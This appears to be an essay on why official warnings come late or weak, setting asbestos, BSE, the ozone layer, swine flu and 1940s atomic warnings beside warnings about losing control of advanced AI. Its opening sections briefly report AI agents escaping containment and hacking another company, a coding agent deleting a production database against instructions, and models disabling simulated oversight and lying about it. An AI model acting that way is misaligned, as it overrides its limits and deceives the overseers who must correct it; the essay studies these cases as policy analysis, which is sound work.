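# Late and insufficient government warnings: historical precedents and the case of losing control of advanced AI

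## What makes a warning late or insufficient

Governments have warned since 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, countries at a summit in England listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the technology's substantial risks (quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing). In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British public body that tests AI models for dangers, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" of this (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

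A warning is a statement to someone able to act that a harm is possible or likely unless something is done. It is official when a government, an intergovernmental meeting or a public body issues it. Official warnings about asbestos, banks and pandemics often came too late or changed too little. We don't yet know whether the same is true of official warnings about AI, because no catastrophic loss of control has occurred. Answering that question requires a fixed definition of the harm and a way to measure lateness before the outcome is known.

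### Loss of control, control incidents and misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition excludes cases in which an AI system misbehaves and an engineer then switches it off.

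The milder event is a control incident, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) acts outside its authorised scope and people later stop it. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Such incidents are evidence about the barriers around agents as well as the agents themselves. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined twenty-two cases and found that the environment around the agent failed in twenty of them.

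Misuse is also distinct from loss of control. A criminal who gets a model to write malware still controls it, since the model is doing what he wants. The *International AI Safety Report* lists malicious use and loss of control under separate headings. The two can overlap, because someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. This is misuse at first, but it becomes loss of control once nobody can call the system back, whatever the person's motive.

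Not everyone accepts this definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared its 2025 version with the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which speaks of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It applied both to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case counted as loss of control under the European definition but not under the other, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition will lead people to raise alarms over small events and leave officials sceptical of warnings about a large one.

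Their own proposal distinguishes three degrees of loss of control: Deviation, Bounded and Strict. They searched 130 works for scenarios, found 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate, and placed each by its severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt. Events that cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold taken from a US national risk assessment, count as Deviations. Human extinction is at the other extreme. They used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the two are not independent, but the scheme still separates a wiped database from a permanent catastrophe.

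*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that most writers on the subject never say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The paper adds that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This account may well be right about control in general, but it is poorly suited to judging warnings, because a warning can only be early or late relative to a harm that has a beginning. The narrower definition, based on whether anyone can regain control, suits that purpose better.

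### Four dates

Four dates are enough to set one case beside another:

- the first credible signal, meaning evidence that a competent person of the time could check and could not reasonably dismiss;
- the first official warning;
- the first binding measure in force, meaning a rule with legal force and a penalty for breaking it;
- the harm.

Whether a warning is late depends on what counts as a credible signal of danger. The *International AI Safety Report* traces worry about controlling machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Governments have had decades to give a warning if such early speculation counts, but a few years at most if the signal has to be a machine observed working against its overseers. The report's examples of that are recent laboratory studies in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. According to *The 2026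 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated August 2026, the evidence still concerns "specific component capabilities" and does not show that current systems can cause full loss of control.

The gap between the first two dates can be the longest when the people who hold the evidence work for an organisation that would rather keep it private. The third date is the day a binding duty takes effect. Pledges therefore do not count, and a statute whose obligations begin years after its passage counts only from when they begin.

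For AI, the fourth date, when the harm occurs, is unknown. Calling the AI warnings late is therefore a forecast, and anyone who does so should estimate when the harm would come.

### The lead-time test

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time needed to check the warning, decide, legislate and put a measure into effect. A warning is in time only if

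lead time ≥ response time.

In a hypothetical case, an inspector reports that a common type of factory boiler will start to burst in 72 months. The ministry needs 12 months to check the claim and 6 to decide, parliament needs 18 to pass a law, and the factories need 24 to replace the boilers. The full response takes 60 months, which leaves a year to spare. If the inspector had reported two years later, 48 months before the first boiler burst, the warning would have been a year too late even if work had started immediately.

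Real inspectors rarely know the month in which the first boiler will burst. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to burst at any moment between year 3 and year 9. A response that takes five years then finishes too late with a probability of (5 − 3) / (9 − 3), or one in three. The ministry could skip its year of checking and finish in four years, which cuts the risk to one in six. But it would also sometimes scrap thousands of sound boilers because an inspector was wrong. A warning that prompts costly action against a harm that would not have occurred is called a false alarm.

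The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. In the boiler case, only the risk of waiting has a figure, a one-in-six chance of disaster during a year of checking. For AI, there are no agreed figures for either risk, and the report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain.

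The test needs to change when harm builds up over decades. Suppose an industry uses a dust for 50 years, and each year of use gives 200 workers an illness that kills them 30 years later, for a total of 10,000 deaths. Doctors warn the government in year 20, and a ban takes five years. The first deaths come in year 30, so if lead time is measured to them, it is ten years and the warning passes easily. But by the time the ban takes effect in year 25, 5,000 workers already have the fatal illness. For slow harms, lead time has to be measured to the exposure, and the test has to show how much harm a warning can still prevent instead of giving a yes or no. This warning could save half the victims, and each further year of delay would add 200 deaths.

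Which version fits AI depends on the kind of loss. The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. This could be sudden. The House of Lords Library also describes a passive kind, in which people stop overseeing systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because competitors are automating too. The passive kind resembles the dust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, notes that older literature treated it as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, and argues that it varies in severity and speed.

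Whether people can recover also matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the usual definition. A measure that arrives after the harm begins still saves something if recovery is possible. The strict form of the test applies when recovery is impossible, because such a measure then saves nothing.

### Late, weak and unheeded warnings

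A late warning leaves too little time for any adequate response. A weak warning arrives in time but is too vague, too hedged or too free of obligations to prompt one. An unheeded warning is timely and specific, and those responsible do not act on it. The boilers can illustrate all three, with times in months:

| Warning | Lead time | Time until new boilers are in place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
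| Timely, specific and acted on | 72 | 60 | +12 |
| Late | 48 | 60 | −12 |
| Weak: the report does not say which boilers, so checking takes 30 months instead of 12 | 72 | 78 | −6 |
| Unheeded: the report lies in a drawer for 24 months | 72 | 84 | −12 |

The failures in the last three rows each need a different remedy, although in all three the boilers burst before the replacements arrive and a newspaper would report that officials knew and did not act in time.

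The remedy for a late warning is to find the fault sooner, perhaps through regular inspections, or to respond faster. Parliament could speed up the response by giving the ministry a standing power to order replacements without a new law. That would remove 18 months and cut the response to 42, so the warning that came 48 months ahead would be in time. Whether a warning is late therefore depends partly on a country's institutions, even if the letter and the date it is sent are the same.

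Speeding up government procedures helps less when a warning is weak, because officials have nothing definite to act on. A warning about boilers, for example, needs to specify which boilers, at what pressure, by what date, and who must do what. A warning can admit uncertainty without being weak. If a government has decided beforehand what it will do when the estimated risk is one chance in three within five years, it can act on that estimate the same day. Hedges weaken a warning when they leave the reader unable to tell what response would be sufficient.

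When a warning goes unheeded, the obstacle is the official who receives it and sets it aside. Remedies have to address that official's position, for example by requiring a public answer by a fixed date, or by moving the decision to an office that does not depend on the goodwill of the industry concerned, such as boiler makers. Better detection or drafting would not help, and more inspectors would only produce more warnings for the official to set aside.

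Late and insufficient warnings overlap in practice. A vague first warning often leads to a precise second one, but by then the time to prepare has run out. Such a case includes both an insufficient warning and a late one, and both problems need fixing.

### Reading history backwards

All of this depends on judging, years later, how clear a warning was when it arrived, which people do badly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read the account with no ending. Four other groups each read it with a different ending, presented as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

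Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Students gave a Gurkha victory 21 per cent without knowing the ending and 38 per cent after reading that the Gurkhas won, so the effect appeared whether or not the reported ending was true. The reported ending also changed which facts the students thought relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other students who did not know it would. Their estimates were still too high. They could not disregard what they had learned, and mostly did not notice that it had affected them.

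Someone investigating a disaster already knows the outcome, like the students in Fischhoff's study who were told the ending, so the memo that predicted the explosion now looks like the most important paper in the file. Investigators can partly guard against this bias by relying on dated records from the time, especially any probabilities people gave. Hindsight bias does not excuse every official, either. Knowing the ending raised the students' estimates, but they would have given the outcome some probability without it, and an official who held a specific written forecast cannot claim that the danger was visible only afterwards.

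The other error is to study only the warnings that came true. Suppose an agency receives 200 warnings in ten years, of which 10 come true, and ignores 8 of those 10. A historian who studies only the disasters will report that officials ignored 80 per cent of the warnings that mattered. But if they also ignored 152 of the other 190, they ignored 80 per cent of the false warnings too. The historian would have to study the false warnings as well to see that the agency could not tell the two kinds apart. Acting on every warning would have led to 10 rescues and 190 false alarms.

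A collection of catastrophes also leaves out the warnings that worked, which are hard to identify. When a government heeds a warning and the harm never comes, the result is a large expense and no disaster, just as when it acts on a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires understanding the mechanism well enough to say what would have happened without the measure. Scientists can do this with some confidence for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The 1976 swine flu warning in the United States appears to have been a false alarm, because the feared epidemic never spread even though the government halted its mass vaccination programme with most Americans still unvaccinated. A fair comparison with AI needs both successful warnings and false alarms alongside the disasters.

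## Asbestos, mad cow disease, the ozone layer and swine flu, 1898 to 2000

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Her evidence was good for its time. Doctors had already attributed cases of lung damage to the work, and a government medical inspector had found sharp, glass-like particles in the dust under a microscope. Her account appeared in the annual report of the Chief Inspector of Factories, which politicians and officials read. According to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), nobody refuted her account or acted on it.

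The first credible signal and the first official warning therefore both date from 1898. The first binding measure, regulations on dust in asbestos factories, followed in 1931, and a British ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999. The harm was spread over many decades. Some workers were ill before Deane wrote, but asbestos imports into what is now the European Union peaked only in the mid-1970s, and the diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Deane's warning was not late, because nearly all the exposure came after 1898.

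Officials had several chances to follow up on Deane's warning. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked in an asbestos carding room. The patient had said that of ten people who worked there, only he was still alive. The inquiry did not check the story or examine the factory's other workers, and it left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Murray may have encouraged this by adding that factories now took more care over dust. In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada, who stood to lose their own money, were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

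The British government finally commissioned a proper survey in the late 1920s. Its investigators, Merewether and Price, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more in the job and in none of those with less than four. The survey probably underestimated the disease, because it missed people who were too ill to work. The 1931 regulations were the first of their kind in the world, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used asbestos, such as insulation workers. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the regulations in 37 years.

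Others kept making Murray's argument about better dust control after his death. Suppose a factory halved its dust in 1950. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear, so nobody could know before the 1970s whether the new level was safe. By then the factory would probably have cut the dust again, and its managers could truthfully say that the bad figures came from conditions that no longer existed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Looking only at survivors also made asbestos work seem safer than it was. A company doctor who visited Canadian mines in 1952 reported that many workers over 70 were still active and vigorous, but his observation left out those who had died.

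Meanwhile, research showed that asbestos was more dangerous than Deane could have known. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had asked him for the study, but they tried to suppress it. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is usually fatal within a year. They traced earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, and some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted the causal link by 1964, but the British regulations of 1969 took no account of either cancer.

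A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated the effect of banning asbestos there in 1965 instead of 1993. The country would have had about 34,000 fewer victims, out of 52,600 that its health ministry expected between 1969 and 2030, and would have saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. That is roughly 1,200 fewer victims for each year the ban came sooner. The European Environment Agency reported the estimate, which is often mistaken for the Agency's own. The estimate assumes that the country could have managed without asbestos in 1965. Gee and Greenberg say that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s and for some uses much earlier, so a total ban in 1965 might have been hard in places, but a partial one was clearly possible.

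I would not call Deane's warning weak, either. She named the dust and the injury, and described the mortality statistics that would settle the matter, which inspectors had no time to collect.

Money is a large part of why the warning went unheeded. Asbestos was cheap because its makers did not pay for the illness it caused. Turner Brothers, an asbestos company in Rochdale, made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, while its payments to the widows of workers with asbestosis, such as £1 a week, had hardly changed since the 1930s.

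### BSE in Britain

In November 1986, British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of other cattle. It was not yet known whether people could catch it from beef. On 20 March 1996, ministers announced that people probably had. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, had killed its first known victim, 19-year-old Stephen Churchill, in May 1995, and it has since killed 178 people in Britain.

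The government that took office in 1997 set up the BSE Inquiry (2000) under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. Its terms of reference covered events up to the day of the announcement and required it to judge the response by "the state of knowledge at the time".

Judged that way, the government seems to have done better at regulating BSE than at informing the public about it. It banned the suspect feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the use of brain, spinal cord and other risky tissue in human food. Both rules were in force years before anyone had shown that BSE could infect people. But ministers and officials told the public very little about why the rules mattered. The Independent reported that Phillips criticised a cover-up in the first six months after the discovery. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2001), the agriculture minister Nick Brown told the House of Commons that ministers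 knew from 24 February 1988 that some civil servants feared a link with human health. Ministers did not share this with the public either.

An expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised in 1989 that the risk to people from mad cow disease was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. People heard repeatedly that beef was safe, but not always that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous parts.

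Reassurance of this kind weakens precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who believes that BSE is no threat to people has little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, and in 1995 inspectors found carcasses with cord still attached. Phillips concluded that the general belief that beef was safe had made people less rigorous in carrying out the rules. Brown told the Commons that a political desire for a "culture of deregulation" had made the enforcement failures worse.

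The Inquiry did not find that the government had lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk was remote and greatly feared an alarmist over-reaction, according to *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, a newspaper report that quotes the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* adds the protection of beef exports as a motive and reports that the Inquiry called the policy "sedation". In this case, the people who received a warning weakened it before passing it on. As a result, when the announcement came in 1996, the public felt betrayed and stopped believing official statements about risk in general.

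### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that then filled spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are almost inert, which is why manufacturers liked them. Molina and Rowland argued that for the same reason nothing would break them down in the lower atmosphere. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and free their chlorine, and the chlorine would attack the ozone that shields living things from that light:

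Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. All this was based on theory and laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978. An international convention in 1985 set no binding limits on CFCs. In May of that year, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third compared with earlier decades. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. The best evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole came from research flights in the same weeks, and scientists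 released the first results about two weeks after the signing.

Substitutes greatly helped this warning succeed where Deane's had failed. Spray cans could switch to other propellants quickly and cheaply. Refrigerators were harder to change, and the American company DuPont had largely stopped looking for replacements in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply them within about five years if regulation created a market. The prospect of regulation thus helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable, whereas asbestos companies had formed cartels that worked to keep substitutes out.

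CFC production was also concentrated. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the industry. A company with replacements to sell also had some reason to want its competitors held to the same limits. Satellite maps based on the Antarctic measurements then showed the public the hole in the ozone layer. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, so governments could correct its initial terms, and in 1990 they used a review to turn the cuts into a complete phase-out.

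The response came somewhat late. Thirteen years passed between the paper and the treaty, and the ozone hole had opened before any country signed. The hole still forms every spring because CFCs last so long in the air. But scientists understand the chemistry well enough to say that much more ozone would have been lost without the treaty.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu strain resembling that of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* why officials took so few cases so seriously. New strains usually appeared at a low level late in one flu season and came back as an epidemic in the next. In 1957 the epidemic had arrived early, when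 doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses.

David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), put four options to his superiors, from doing nothing to a full federal programme. He recommended that the government buy 200 million doses and that the states plan how to give them to everyone. President Gerald Ford agreed and set aside $135 million. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December, and the epidemic never came.

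Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. The CDC puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or around 400 cases among 40 million people. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), estimated that this side effect caused about one death per two million vaccinations, or some 20 in all.

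Spending the money was less foolish than it now looks. The flu epidemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could prevent half of such a loss, a 7 per cent chance of an epidemic would have justified spending $135 million. This estimate leaves out the side effects and much else, but it shows that a reasonable decision can lead to a false alarm.

In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make a vaccine with the decision to give it to the whole population. The manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks because they had to buy eggs in which to grow the virus, but the decision to vaccinate could have waited. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. One member of the CDC's advisory committee did suggest a stockpile.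 Sencer and a few others dismissed the idea, by some accounts during a coffee break, because they thought distribution would take too long. Sceptics in the states later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

Without a trigger, nobody knew what evidence should change the plan. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of an epidemic, which they called a strong possibility of unknown probability. As summer passed without another outbreak, Ford had no way to tell whether the danger had shrunk. One participant described the committee's reasoning as a table with four boxes, one for each combination of programme or no programme and epidemic or no epidemic. Only an epidemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm. A programme without an epidemic was classed as good public health, so the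 table included no harm from a false alarm.

The swine flu false alarm cost money, led to injuries and also hurt the CDC's credibility. Almost everyone had told Sencer that there probably wouldn't be an epidemic, yet neither he nor his superiors seem to have considered how that outcome would affect the agency's reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would dismiss the CDC's next warning as another false alarm, even if it was right.

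### How the "Late lessons" studies chose their cases

Much of this history reaches policymakers through the two "Late lessons" volumes, so their selection of cases matters. For the first, the European Environment Agency asked experts on 14 hazards to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and draw lessons. In all 14 cases, there had been warnings but preventive action had not followed. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but said they received no suitable ones.

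The European Environment Agency chose the topics for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) on the advice of the volume's editors, an advisory board, members of the Agency's scientific committee, and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that the American asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff had helped to found. The chapters are by people who had studied their cases for years, and some had taken part in them. This gives the volumes their detail, but it also means that people who already believed a warning had been ignored chose and wrote most of the histories. Outside reviewers checked the chapters, but this could not correct for the selection of cases, which are a collection of failures rather than a fair sample of warnings.

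The first volume ended with twelve lessons. Most concern how to assess a technology, for instance by looking for blind spots, comparing alternatives and listening to people with local knowledge. Two are clearly about institutions. The tenth is that governments should keep regulators independent of interested parties. BSE illustrates the problem, because the British agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety until a separate Food Standards Agency opened in 2000. The eleventh is that governments should reduce "institutional obstacles to learning and action", which is hard to disagree with but doesn't specify who should do what.

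Two more lessons depend on institutions in practice. The second is to provide long-term monitoring, which rarely serves anyone's short-term needs and so requires a body with a standing duty to do it. The twelfth is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern, which requires somebody with the power to act. The first volume's preface suggested that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information, and the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats the remark. On that view, better science alone would not have saved many of the asbestos workers.

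### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the 2013 volume to fill the gap in the first one. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

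Four cases passed:

- the swine flu programme;
- the American requirement of 1977 for warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials believed could cause cancer;
- the reluctance of American regulators to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs;
- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and trade-offs in which reducing one risk increased another.

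Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not hold back justified precaution. The first conclusion goes further than their evidence. They show that critics often mislabel cases as false alarms. But four out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that were right, which is little evidence of how often precautionary rules are mistaken. If regulators had adopted 1,000 such rules and 300 were needless, critics might still have written about only 88 and been wrong about most of them.

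Their definition also excludes much of what the critics object to. A very expensive rule against a tiny risk does not count as a false alarm, because the risk is real. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which began in 1998 with a study of 12 children, does not count either, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link with autism, but vaccination rates in Britain still fell.

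### The dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known argument against it in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that regulation creates risks too, so a strong version of the principle forbids both the regulation and the thing it regulates. In his view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one risk and overlook the others. For example, a country that stops building nuclear power stations may burn more coal, which produces deadly smoke.

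Asbestos protected buildings from fire. According to a 1919 estimate, it could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. As late as 1967, the medical journal *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to ban the material in all circumstances. The journal badly underestimated the deaths from asbestos, but it was right that a ban had drawbacks.

The European Environment Agency's replies to Sunstein vary in quality. Its *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition on businesses that face short-term costs and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. That may be true of many opponents, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's argument, which would be equally strong or weak whoever made it. Gee and Greenberg give a better reply, that a precaution's expected benefits must be significant in relation to its costs. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel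 Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution is acceptable only if the standard of evidence that justifies it would not also rule it out, which removes the contradiction.

With that condition, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people consider the costs. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should be enough, and on this question the law has moved some way towards the Agency's position. When Canada challenged the French asbestos ban, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2001 that a country may rely on qualified scientists who are in a minority, and need not quantify the risk.

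The drawbacks of precaution also depend on which measure a government picks. In the late 1970s American officials worried that nitrites, which preserve meat, could form substances that cause cancer. A ban might have brought back botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. The officials instead required less nitrite and the addition of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the suspect substances. Early action on asbestos need not have meant a ban either, since the French inspector of 1906 had described equipment for catching the dust at its source.

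Acting in stages, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu, is another way to limit the harm from a mistake, but people can die before the later stages begin. *Reflections* accepts that nobody can recognise a new killer flu until some people have died of it. That may be tolerable if doctors can vaccinate a country within two months. With asbestos, a government that waited for deaths before acting would have acted decades after the victims had breathed the dust.

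## The atomic scientists' warnings and the failure of international control, 1944 to 1949

Unlike Lucy Deane, who could point to sick workers, the physicists who warned about atomic weapons in 1944 had no victims to point to, because nobody had yet built a bomb. They warned of the destruction of Japanese cities, which began at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and of an arms race, in which the United States had no nuclear-armed competitor until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A warning could therefore come too late to prevent the bombings and still leave years to prevent the arms race.

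### Bohr's approaches to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out much of the theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. In England he learned of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb with British help. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, described Bohr's response in a 1964 talk that Meade (2023) published in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr expected that the alliance with the Soviet Union would end with the war and that an arms race would follow. He wanted someone with President Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin privately and early, as one ally to another. Under his plan, the West would offer to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and every country would open its laboratories and factories to the others.

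Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had not prepared Churchill for the subject, and Bohr, who was usually hard to follow, had little chance to speak. Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length in late August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which used the British code name for the project. In it they rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

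Bohr's main purpose was to bring in the Russians, and he had not proposed telling the world. After a meeting with Roosevelt and Cherwell, Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that he believed Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, the use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. Bush's account of Bohr's ideas left out the Russians.

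Bohr was partly to blame for the confusion. His memorandum of July 1944 warned of "a perpetual menace to human security", as he recalled in the *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), but gave no details of how control would work. In March 1945 he wrote another, warning that an offer made after weapons programmes were well advanced would look like coercion. Roosevelt died the next month, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read it.

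### The Franck Report

Secretary of War Henry Stimson then set up an Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June 1945 it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report to Stimson that argued against this.

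*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would let the United States keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. It argued that buying up the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits of its own.

Franck and his colleagues argued that staying ahead in a nuclear arms race would not make the United States safe. A country with fewer bombs could hide them in American cities and set them off together, and fear of falling further behind might tempt it to strike first. The United States would suffer badly because so much of its industry and population was crowded into a few large cities. The scientists thought only an international agreement or scattering the country's cities and factories could protect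 it.

The Franck Report argued that an agreement on international control needed trust, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy much of it. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

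The scientists also had an argument for readers who thought a treaty was hopeless. They said the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States should reveal nothing and use the time to extend its lead. Early use was therefore a mistake whether or not a treaty was possible. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that other countries would hold back until they knew that a bomb worked. The Soviet Union already had a programme, although Hiroshima sped it up. The scientists also weighed American lives lost in the war with Japan against lives saved in future, but gave no figures for either.

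The scientists forecast that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the American monopoly would last twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. It tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States and ten after Hiroshima, though it still had far fewer weapons. Spies helped the Soviet programme, so the scientists were right partly for a reason they had not given. They also thought the race was likely to end in war, but no nuclear war has followed.

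The report went to the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer among them, who replied on 16 June that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. But they recommended talking to the allies about the future before using the bomb, and the committee agreed. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman remarked to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. He left his own interpreter behind to keep the conversation casual.

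### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had urged the American government in 1939 to start a bomb programme. In July 1945 he tried to reach Truman directly. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. The petition's case was moral, but Szilard also warned in it that if rival powers held such weapons without controls, every American city would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation.

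Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the *Szilard Petition* before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard wanted scientists to put their objection on record, as he explained in a passage quoted in a memoir from Indiana University, and had not expected the petition to stop the bombing. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was already following Szilard, and that on 4 July Groves asked Churchill's science adviser how to combat him and his colleagues.

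| Warning | Time before Hiroshima | Time before the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr to Churchill, May 1944 | 15 months | 63 months |
| Bohr to Roosevelt, August 1944 | 11 months | 60 months |
| Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | 8 weeks | 50 months |
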